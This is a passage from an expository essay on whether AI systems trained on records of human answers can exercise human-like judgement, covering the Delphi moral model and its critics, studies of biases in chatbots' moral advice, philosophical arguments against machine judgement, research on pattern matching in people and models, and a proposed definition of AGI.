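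Visitors were looking for failures and eventually sent more than four million queries, so their examples do not show how often Delphi went wrong. The examples do help explain its good result on the 259 situations, where the added words were usually real reasons, such as a child in danger or a house with no neighbours. A system could do well on those situations either by weighing the reasons or by having learned the typical effect of many phrases. The two methods would give different answers when somebody adds a phrase that only has the form of a reason.

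Delphi's makers updated it several times. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* found that Delphi then answered the question about genocide with "It's wrong", and that visitors had to tick boxes acknowledging its limitations before using it. The corrected answer is only weak evidence that Delphi would answer another unusual question correctly.

### From what people said to what is right

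Most public criticism of Delphi concerned particular answers. Talat and colleagues argue that the project would be mistaken even if Delphi never gave a shocking answer, and that such a system is "unsafe at any accuracy".

Their argument starts from the training data, which pair descriptions of situations with what workers said about them. Training lowers the log-loss on the workers' replies, so at best the model reproduces the result of polling the same population at the same time. If 60% of those workers would call an act wrong, a system that gives the most likely reply will answer "It's wrong".

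The poll is descriptive because it reports opinions, while the printed sentence "It's wrong" is normative, meaning that it concerns how people ought to act. Talat and colleagues hold that a system producing such sentences issues moral prescriptions whatever its makers intend. Nothing in the training justifies moving from a descriptive claim to a normative one, because the loss depends only on what the workers said, and the system simply treats the prevailing view as correct.

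For some questions, it is reasonable to rely on the average of many people's answers. When a crowd at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close, and anyone could check it by weighing the ox. Talat and colleagues say that moral judgements can't be checked this way and that majorities have been badly wrong, citing the past acceptance of slavery and the hostility to Roma people that is still the majority view in parts of Europe. They call deriving norms from existing judgements "populism without democracy". Moral views improved because dissenters argued with the majority, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible.

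They also object to the claim that the Norm Bank is better for containing diverse views. Conflicting verdicts on the same act are to be expected in a description of opinion, but they make a guide to conduct self-contradictory.

One of Jiang and colleagues' own tests shows how easily claims about how the world is get mixed up with claims about how it ought to be. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as a bias. Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements, and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, its answers contradicted only 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been descriptions of the world rather than moral judgements.

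### The makers' reply

In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of American participants and does not prescribe moral truth. They release the Norm Bank without endorsing its verdicts and write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday decisions.

This answers part of the objection. Delphi could print "most of these workers would call it wrong", a prediction that a survey could check. It would still be a fairly poor description of opinion, since it leaves out how much people disagree. The reply is less convincing for some of Delphi's uses. Jiang and colleagues had it choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and others used it to steer game-playing programs away from harmful actions. In those uses, a prediction about workers' opinions serves as a rule for what a program should write or do,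 even if it is labelled a prediction.

Jiang and colleagues defend starting from examples on the grounds that general rules conflict. Lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks a rule against lying, and telling the truth breaks one against hurting people. Examples also leave less room for the researchers' own values. They trace the approach to the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later held that ethics has to "work from both ends". People sometimes revise a principle that conflicts with a firm judgement about a case, and sometimes give up a common judgement that conflicts with a principle of justice. Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium, and Delphi carries out only the part that starts from cases.

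Delphi+ is one of two extensions to Delphi that add some direction from the researchers. They chose 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three workers check each answer. Training on the corrections cut the disagreements with human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. The workers still supplied the verdicts, but the researchers decided which gaps to fill.

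The other extension, Delphi-Hybrid, uses ten explicit principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It splits a situation into parts, rewords it in several ways and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It then adds verdicts from the principles, marks contradictory pairs and searches for the most consistent overall judgement. Delphi alone gave a neutral verdict on "mass genocide for greater good". The hybrid also took into account Delphi's negative verdict on "mass genocide" and the rule against killing, and its overall verdict was that the act was wrong.

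The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on morally extreme questions from the public website, and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Anyone can also trace which verdicts led to its conclusion. But the researchers had to choose Gert's principles and decide how to apply them, so their own values again influence the system. This was inevitable once they aimed to do more than reproduce typical opinion.

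### Typical opinion, considered opinion and the right answer

A moral verdict can be correct by at least three standards. Typical opinion is what most people in a given population say when asked. Considered opinion is what they would say after learning the relevant facts, hearing objections and removing contradictions from their views. The right answer is what is in fact right, if anything is.

Suppose a pollster asks people in a town whether landlords may turn away Roma families, and 60% say yes. The pollster then asks how they would feel if landlords refused them because of who their parents were, gives them figures on how Roma tenants behave, and lets them argue for a day. When asked again, 30% say yes. The first figure is the town's typical opinion and the second is its considered opinion. Neither makes the refusal right or wrong, and someone who thinks it is wrong thinks so whatever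 the second figure is.

Typical opinion, considered opinion and the right answer each need a different test. A survey measures typical opinion. Measuring considered opinion takes more time and money, and the result may depend on who presents the objections. There is no agreed answer key for whether a moral judgement is right, so people can only argue about that. Delphi's scores measure only how well it matches the typical opinion of a narrow group of workers.

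Replacing the workers with an expert does not remove the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program trained by a medical ethicist. For each case, she rated how strongly four duties, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, applied, and then said which response was right. The program could learn only from someone who gave a definite answer every time, and could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Its advice approximated one person's opinion, though that opinion may well have been carefully considered.

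Human-like judgement, as defined here, is closest to considered opinion, since it depends on what people treat as reasons and which judgements they would defend. Someone who condemns drunk driving but excuses having a few beers while driving will usually give up one verdict once they see the two side by side.

### Advice that readers prefer

General-purpose chatbots now give far more moral advice than Delphi did, and readers often like it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge its quality. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies. In one, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than ordinary people's, though the differences were small. In the other, 900 people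 rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas against that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". GPT-4o's advice was rated higher on every measure, including correctness, except nuance, where there was no significant difference.

That is a strong result for a model compared with a professional, but the raters were again judging correctness by typical opinion, this time about advice. If an ethicist thinks a problem through and reaches an unpopular conclusion, raters may score the advice lower because of it. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions to an AI system's moral verdicts depend partly on whether the verdicts match their own beliefs.

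Style may matter too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes GPT-4's good ratings to the way it writes. The human texts came from undergraduates, who had less reason than a columnist to polish them. Developers also train chatbots on which replies people prefer, so their advice probably pleases readers.

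A more basic difficulty is that each reader sees only one answer to one version of a dilemma. If a model gave the opposite advice when the question was worded differently, both answers could still be thoughtful, well written and highly rated, so rating answers one at a time would not reveal the inconsistency.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for this kind of reversal in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first study described in their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people representative of the American population. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set the best overall result against a moral rule, the models usually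 favoured doing nothing, a preference psychologists call omission bias, and they did so more strongly than people.

A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording of the question, which separates two biases. In an invented example, a nurse has seen a colleague steal medicine. If the nurse asks a model "Should I report her?", it answers no 80% of the time. If the nurse asks "Should I keep quiet?", it answers no 60% of the time, in effect advising the nurse to report her.

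| Question | Says no (%) | Advises doing nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Should I report her? | 80 | 80 |
| Should I keep quiet? | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 60 |

If wording made no difference, the two figures for "no" would add up to 100 however often the model favoured reporting, so their average would be 50. An average of 70 therefore shows a bias towards the word "no", which can be detected without knowing the right answer. The 60% for doing nothing could reflect either a bias or a sensible view of this particular case, so Cheung and colleagues needed the human answers for comparison.

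Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no", so they reversed their advice when the question was worded the opposite way. GPT-4o was an exception in the preprint. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in models on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people showed neither bias on these dilemmas. The last study compared models with and without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and traced the biases to that training. The biases are therefore unlikely to come from copying people's answers too closely.

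Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that an even smaller change, labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", changed models' choices. They conclude that earlier findings about how well models' moral judgements match people's cannot be upheld. A system that depends on such labels fails by all three standards, since no one thinks a label affects what is right.

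### Which changes should matter?

Moral judgement requires responding to relevant changes in a case as well as ignoring irrelevant ones. A system that called every act wrong would never be misled by wording, but it would also condemn killing a bear to save a child. A good test should therefore make both kinds of change to the same cases. Delphi's makers mostly tested changes that should alter a verdict, while Cheung and colleagues tested changes in wording that should not.

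*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) partly combines the two by giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas, options and rating scales that earlier studies had given to people. It also checks for effects of the order and labels of the options. It reports that the models' judgements vary with context and do not simply favour whatever helps the most people. When a model declined to answer, the researchers told it to choose, so some answers are ones it would not normally give a user. Dilemmas also usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference a model responded to.

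*A moral Turing test*, also from 2026, comes closer to isolating one feature, although its models are two old versions of GPT-3.5. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, but fewer would push someone off a footbridge to stop it. The models' answers showed the same pattern. This counts in their favour if the standard is typical opinion. Whether it shows good judgement depends on whether pushing a person really is worse than pulling a lever, or only feels worse. Philosophers have defended both views, so anyone who builds a test of relevant and irrelevant changes has to decide whether this change is relevant.

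## Can training on records of human answers produce human judgement?

The doubts about Delphi, Centaur and the models that rated news sites have something in common. Each system matched people's answers fairly well, and critics replied that it need not have reached them as people do. Set out in full, the sceptical argument has three premises:

- Training rewards a system for matching recorded outputs.
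- Many different procedures give the same outputs on the record.
- Whether a system judges depends on which procedure it uses, or on what it would do in cases outside the record.

The sceptic concludes that a good match with the record is not evidence of judgement.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose a school, before testing a new essay-marking program, thinks there is a 10% chance that the program follows the argument, a 30% chance that it counts words, and a 60% chance that it uses some method too crude to match the graders. The program then agrees with the graders on 96 essays out of 100, which rules out the crude methods. The chance that it follows the argument rises to 25%, and the chance that it counts words to 75%. The match is therefore some evidence of judgement, but word counting is still three times as likely, as it was before the test.

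The argument also doesn't imply that the program cannot judge, since the same marked essays might have taught it to follow arguments. Anyone who claims that such training can never produce judgement has to show either that it could not teach a program to follow arguments or that a program that followed them would still not be judging.

### Arguments that it never can

In 2019 the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. A system reckons when it manipulates representations it receives as input, he explains in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. Early AI programs did this through long chains of logic about a few facts, and deep-learning systems do it by combining huge numbers of weak correlations. His book describes judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", in a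 passage the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, compares judgment to practical wisdom.

Cantwell Smith imagines seeing a cup of coffee seem to leap two inches into the air. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that an earthquake had begun, because he knows that cups don't leap. In his view, a system can respond like this only if it distinguishes the world from its own representations of the world and cares whether they are right, so something must be at stake for it. A better model of the world would not be enough, because no finite model includes everything that may turn out to matter, just as a child can do everything they were told and still let a disaster happen.

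Testers could check part of this by giving a system an impossible sensor reading and seeing whether it looks for a fault. It is much harder to see how they would test for caring. Cantwell Smith also describes judgment as a standard people should aspire to, so a system could fall short of it and still judge about as well as most people usually do.

Walter Quattrociocchi and two colleagues base their case on how language models work. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they list seven differences between the two.

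| Difference | People | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and contact with others | Start from text |
| Parsing | See objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and a feel for physics and other minds | Use associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
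| Causality | Reason about causes and what might have been | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Have something to lose if they are wrong | Have nothing at stake |

They describe text generation as a random walk in which the model repeatedly picks the next token according to its probabilities. More data makes the probabilities more accurate, but in their view it never gives the model a way to check whether a statement is true. They say training on human feedback only shifts the probabilities. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body.

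Describing text generation as a random walk is weak support for the claim. The probability of each token depends on everything written so far, so the description fits anything that produces text one word at a time, including a mathematician dictating a proof. It leaves open what calculation produces the probabilities, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The seven differences are also of different kinds. A model that has only read text has never touched a patient, and nothing happens to it if the patient dies. But experiments are needed to determine whether it can reason about causes. The point about metacognition is true only in a limited sense, because a model can output "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that this is just more text and does not reflect any internal sense of doubt. One could test this by checking whether the model gives this answer more often on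 questions it would otherwise get wrong.

The most sweeping argument comes from Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being in its surroundings. Their main reason is that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that averages over many cases may not predict what happens in one case over time.

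They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so after 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 130 times the starting amount. But one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so a player with 50 of each has about 0.5% of the starting amount left. A few enormous winners account for the high average. Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour is far less regular than this gamble. If new kinds of cases keep arising, low error on past cases does not guarantee low error on future ones.

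They consider two replies. The first is based on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They answer that the theorem does not establish whether training will find the right network, and that it applies to a fixed function, and they think intelligence is not one. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. They answer that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

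Both answers are reasonable, but they don't establish that machines can't judge, because a method that isn't guaranteed to work may still work. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds adequately to new situations without preparation, so coping with an unpredictable world evidently doesn't require a complete model of it. They would need to show why a computer requires one. To mark essays well, a program has to follow arguments, which is a much smaller task than simulating the graders' brains.

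Landgrebe and Smith concede that flaws in benchmarks do not prove their thesis, but they predict that constantly renewed tests will show machines failing on material unlike their training data. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against this prediction, though those games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Training without recorded answers

The premise that training rewards matching recorded outputs holds for Delphi, Centaur and the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. But reinforcement learning from checked answers rewards any solution that passes the check, even one no person has written. Landgrebe and Smith miss this when they say that all language models are trained by supervised learning, which is learning from examples that come with the right output.

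This reply applies only where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether somebody was right to break a promise, so for questions like that the reward has to come from people's opinions or from a model that predicts them. People talk about judgement most often when discussing questions of this kind.

The sceptic can also reword the premise to say that training rewards whatever the checker accepts, whether the patch is tidy or tangled, and the rest of the argument still works.

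### What varied examples rule out

Many procedures fit any finite record, but varied examples can reduce their number quickly. Suppose 1,000 shortcuts all give the right marks on a school's essays, and each independently has a 50% chance of failing on each new kind of essay. After ten new kinds, about one shortcut will be left. After 20, the chance that any is left is about one in a thousand. A million more essays of the original kind would rule out none of them. Real shortcuts tend to work or fail together, because length, formal vocabulary and long sentences often occur in the same essays, so ruling them out would take more than 20 kinds.

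A model that learns from very varied text might therefore represent some of the real structure behind it. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) used short everyday problems with two possible answers to look for such structure inside language models. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the solver has to say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali (it is still north). Changing "north" to "south" in the problem should change the answer, but changing the painting to a mountain should not.

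Researchers examined attention heads, the model components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran a model on an altered problem, copied one head's output into a run on the original problem, and measured how far this moved the model towards the wrong answer. Some heads had more effect when the relation had changed, and others when the object had changed.

The models therefore contained parts that track abstract relations. But in Gemma 4 12B, one of Google's smaller models, the pattern of right and wrong answers soon stopped resembling people's when the researchers switched off the heads that respond to objects. Switching off the heads that track relations reduced this resemblance less than switching off heads at random. Across 15 models combined, the object heads again mattered most to the resemblance.

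This is weaker evidence against abstract reasoning than it may seem. The object heads had a built-in advantage in explaining people's errors, because people do better with some objects than others and a head that ignores the object cannot account for that difference. But a head that tracks "north of" in a few hundred short problems may capture very little of what people know about directions. The researchers also could not look inside the most accurate models.

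### People match patterns too

People's results on these problems cast doubt on the sceptic's assumption that they use a better procedure than a model's shortcuts. The 142 participants were right only 71% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They did better on compass directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting or a box. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% correctly answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer when the coffee was replaced with stew.

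The 46 models that Studdiford and Lupyan tested often made similar errors. Gemma 4 12B was right 61% of the time and did badly on largely the same kinds of problem as people did, with a correlation of 0.89. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. In a second group, people who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again when they saw it later, and some gave reasons for their wrong answers.

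Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns in everyday reasoning. Errors from pattern matching therefore can't prove that models don't reason unless they also prove that people don't.

Some of the human answers, however, may be more sensible than their scores suggest. People usually mention a stove because it matters to what happens next, and stew is more likely than coffee to be put on one. A participant who assumed that Ali was heating the stew was responding to a reason, though not one the problem was meant to test.

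The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, partly because they avoided mistakes that people often made. For example, some participants answered as if turning around changed which side of a painting they were on, though few would defend that answer if someone pointed it out. Whether avoiding such mistakes makes a model's judgement less human-like depends on the definition. If human-like judgement means going by the considerations people treat as reasons, a model that never makes this mistake may be closer to it than the participants' answers were.

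### A small model for each problem

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest that people in a new situation build a small mental model of whatever seems relevant and reason within it, rather than relying only on familiar patterns. They built a system that works this way and compared its answers with people's.

The system combines Llama 3.1 70B, the language model Centaur was made from, with probabilistic programs. These programs describe how causes and chance produce events. Llama reads about a sports tournament and translates the results and questions into code. It then lists background knowledge that seems relevant, such as the fact that stronger athletes row faster, and writes a program that includes it. A computer runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the known results, and uses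 the rest to answer the questions.

Suppose half of all athletes are strong and win 80% of their matches, and the others are weak and win 30%. Kim wins three matches and then loses one. Among 10,000 simulated athletes, about 512 strong ones and 95 weak ones have that record. The chance that Kim is strong is therefore 512/607, or 84%, down from 95% before the loss.

People answered questions about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. One group of 78 read detailed descriptions of how each sport worked, and another of 80 read vaguer ones. A further 20 people also read new details that other participants had made up, such as an energy drink or a pulled shoulder muscle. Everyone gave five guesses per question to show how uncertain they were.

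The system generally matched people better than Llama alone did, whether or not Llama wrote out its reasoning first. The gap was largest when the descriptions included the made-up details. Llama did about as well as the system on the biathlon, which participants found unfamiliar. Wong and colleagues noticed that one surprising loss sometimes cancelled or reversed the effect of all the earlier evidence on Llama's answers. In the example, this would mean putting Kim's chance of being strong at 50% or lower.

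Neither the system nor Llama fully reproduced the spread of people's guesses. The system's guesses were about as close to people's, measured by earth-mover's distance, as the guesses of two halves of the human group were to each other. But people's guesses bunched around particular values, while the system's were too evenly spread. Llama's guesses also bunched, but often around the wrong values.

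The comparison did not include a reasoning model, which would probably have done better than Llama. The researchers also gave the system sample programs for other sports, and it had trouble with the order of events until they added code to handle it.

As with Centaur, a good fit doesn't prove that people use the same procedure. People may well match patterns when a question seems familiar and build something like a model when they have to combine the results of several matches.

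The experiment is also relevant to the claim that training on human records can never produce judgement. Llama learned from text which considerations matter in a canoe race, and the program combined them consistently. If a system like this can judge, training on text supplied an essential part of that ability, but not all of it.

### If behaviour is what counts

If judgement is a matter of behaviour, the answer depends on how a system handles new cases, whatever its training. Alan Turing similarly proposed in 1950 to ask whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation instead of whether it could think. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that leading models now routinely pass Turing's test, and conclude that matching people's outputs is not enough. A defender of behavioural tests could instead conclude that a conversation covers too few kinds of cases.

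The common objection that a system could store every answer in a table and judge nothing holds only for small problems. If the right verdict depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a case, the table needs about a million entries. If it depends on 100 facts, the table needs about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could store. A system that does well across such a range of cases has to work out its answers from something much smaller than a list of them, though it may not do so as people do.

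Cantwell Smith would still object that nothing matters to such a system. Testing the system on more new cases won't settle that disagreement, because it is about what judgement is rather than what the system will do.

How a system reaches its answers also matters to people who care only about behaviour, because nobody can test every case beforehand. A hospital can't test a diagnostic system on a disease that has not yet appeared. If its engineers know that the system relies on the hospital's own way of labelling scans, they can predict that it will fail at other hospitals, even if it has passed every test.

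### Abilities without a good test

Anyone who judges a system by its behaviour has to decide which abilities to test. Chollet avoids a list of abilities by defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a list from psychology. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and they divide these into the abilities described by the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory mainly through factor analysis, which groups tests together when the same people tend to do well on them.

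The proposal gives ten abilities equal weight, with up to 10 points for each.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
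| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no newer ones on their website. The zeros for storing memories show why a list of abilities is useful. Few of the usual benchmarks would have revealed that GPT-5, which had full marks in mathematics, could not retain new information from one occasion to the next.

The proposal has no fixed set of questions, and testers may use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for the tests, but it also means that two teams of testers could give the same model different scores.

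The totals are also hard to interpret. A system could score 90 without being able to store any new memories. This does not affect the definition, since only 100 counts as AGI, but it makes the total a poor guide to how far away AGI is. The total depends on the choice to weight all the abilities equally. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 51.

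Factor analysis finds abilities in which people differ. If almost everyone can do something, testing it won't distinguish between people, and factor analysis may miss the ability. For example, nearly any adult who smells smoke during an exam will stop answering questions, so no intelligence test measures whether people can respond this way. A machine might lack that ability and still get full marks. Abilities that go together in people also don't have to go together in machines. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory for other things, but a computer program that can repeat the list may be able to do nothing else.

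Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the body. They refer readers to the debate among psychologists about the theory itself. Their list includes planning and understanding what other people believe, but not moral judgement or deciding which sources to trust.

Some missing abilities would be fairly easy to test. To find out whether a system knows when to withhold an answer, testers could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −w for a wrong answer. If the system has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

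p − w(1 − p)

on average, which is above 0 only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). With w = 3, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Ordinary accuracy sets w at 0, so guessing never costs anything, and the score doesn't show whether a system can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

It is much harder to test whether a system notices a consideration that nobody has mentioned, which is a large part of what Cantwell Smith means by judgment. Mitchell connects his view with the door marked "Everything Else" in Grover's museum. Testers can write a question about an overlooked consideration only after they have thought of it, and once they publish the question, developers can train models on similar ones. Testers could instead collect cases that surprised experienced doctors or judges after a model's training had ended, but each case would be new only until a later model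 trained on it.
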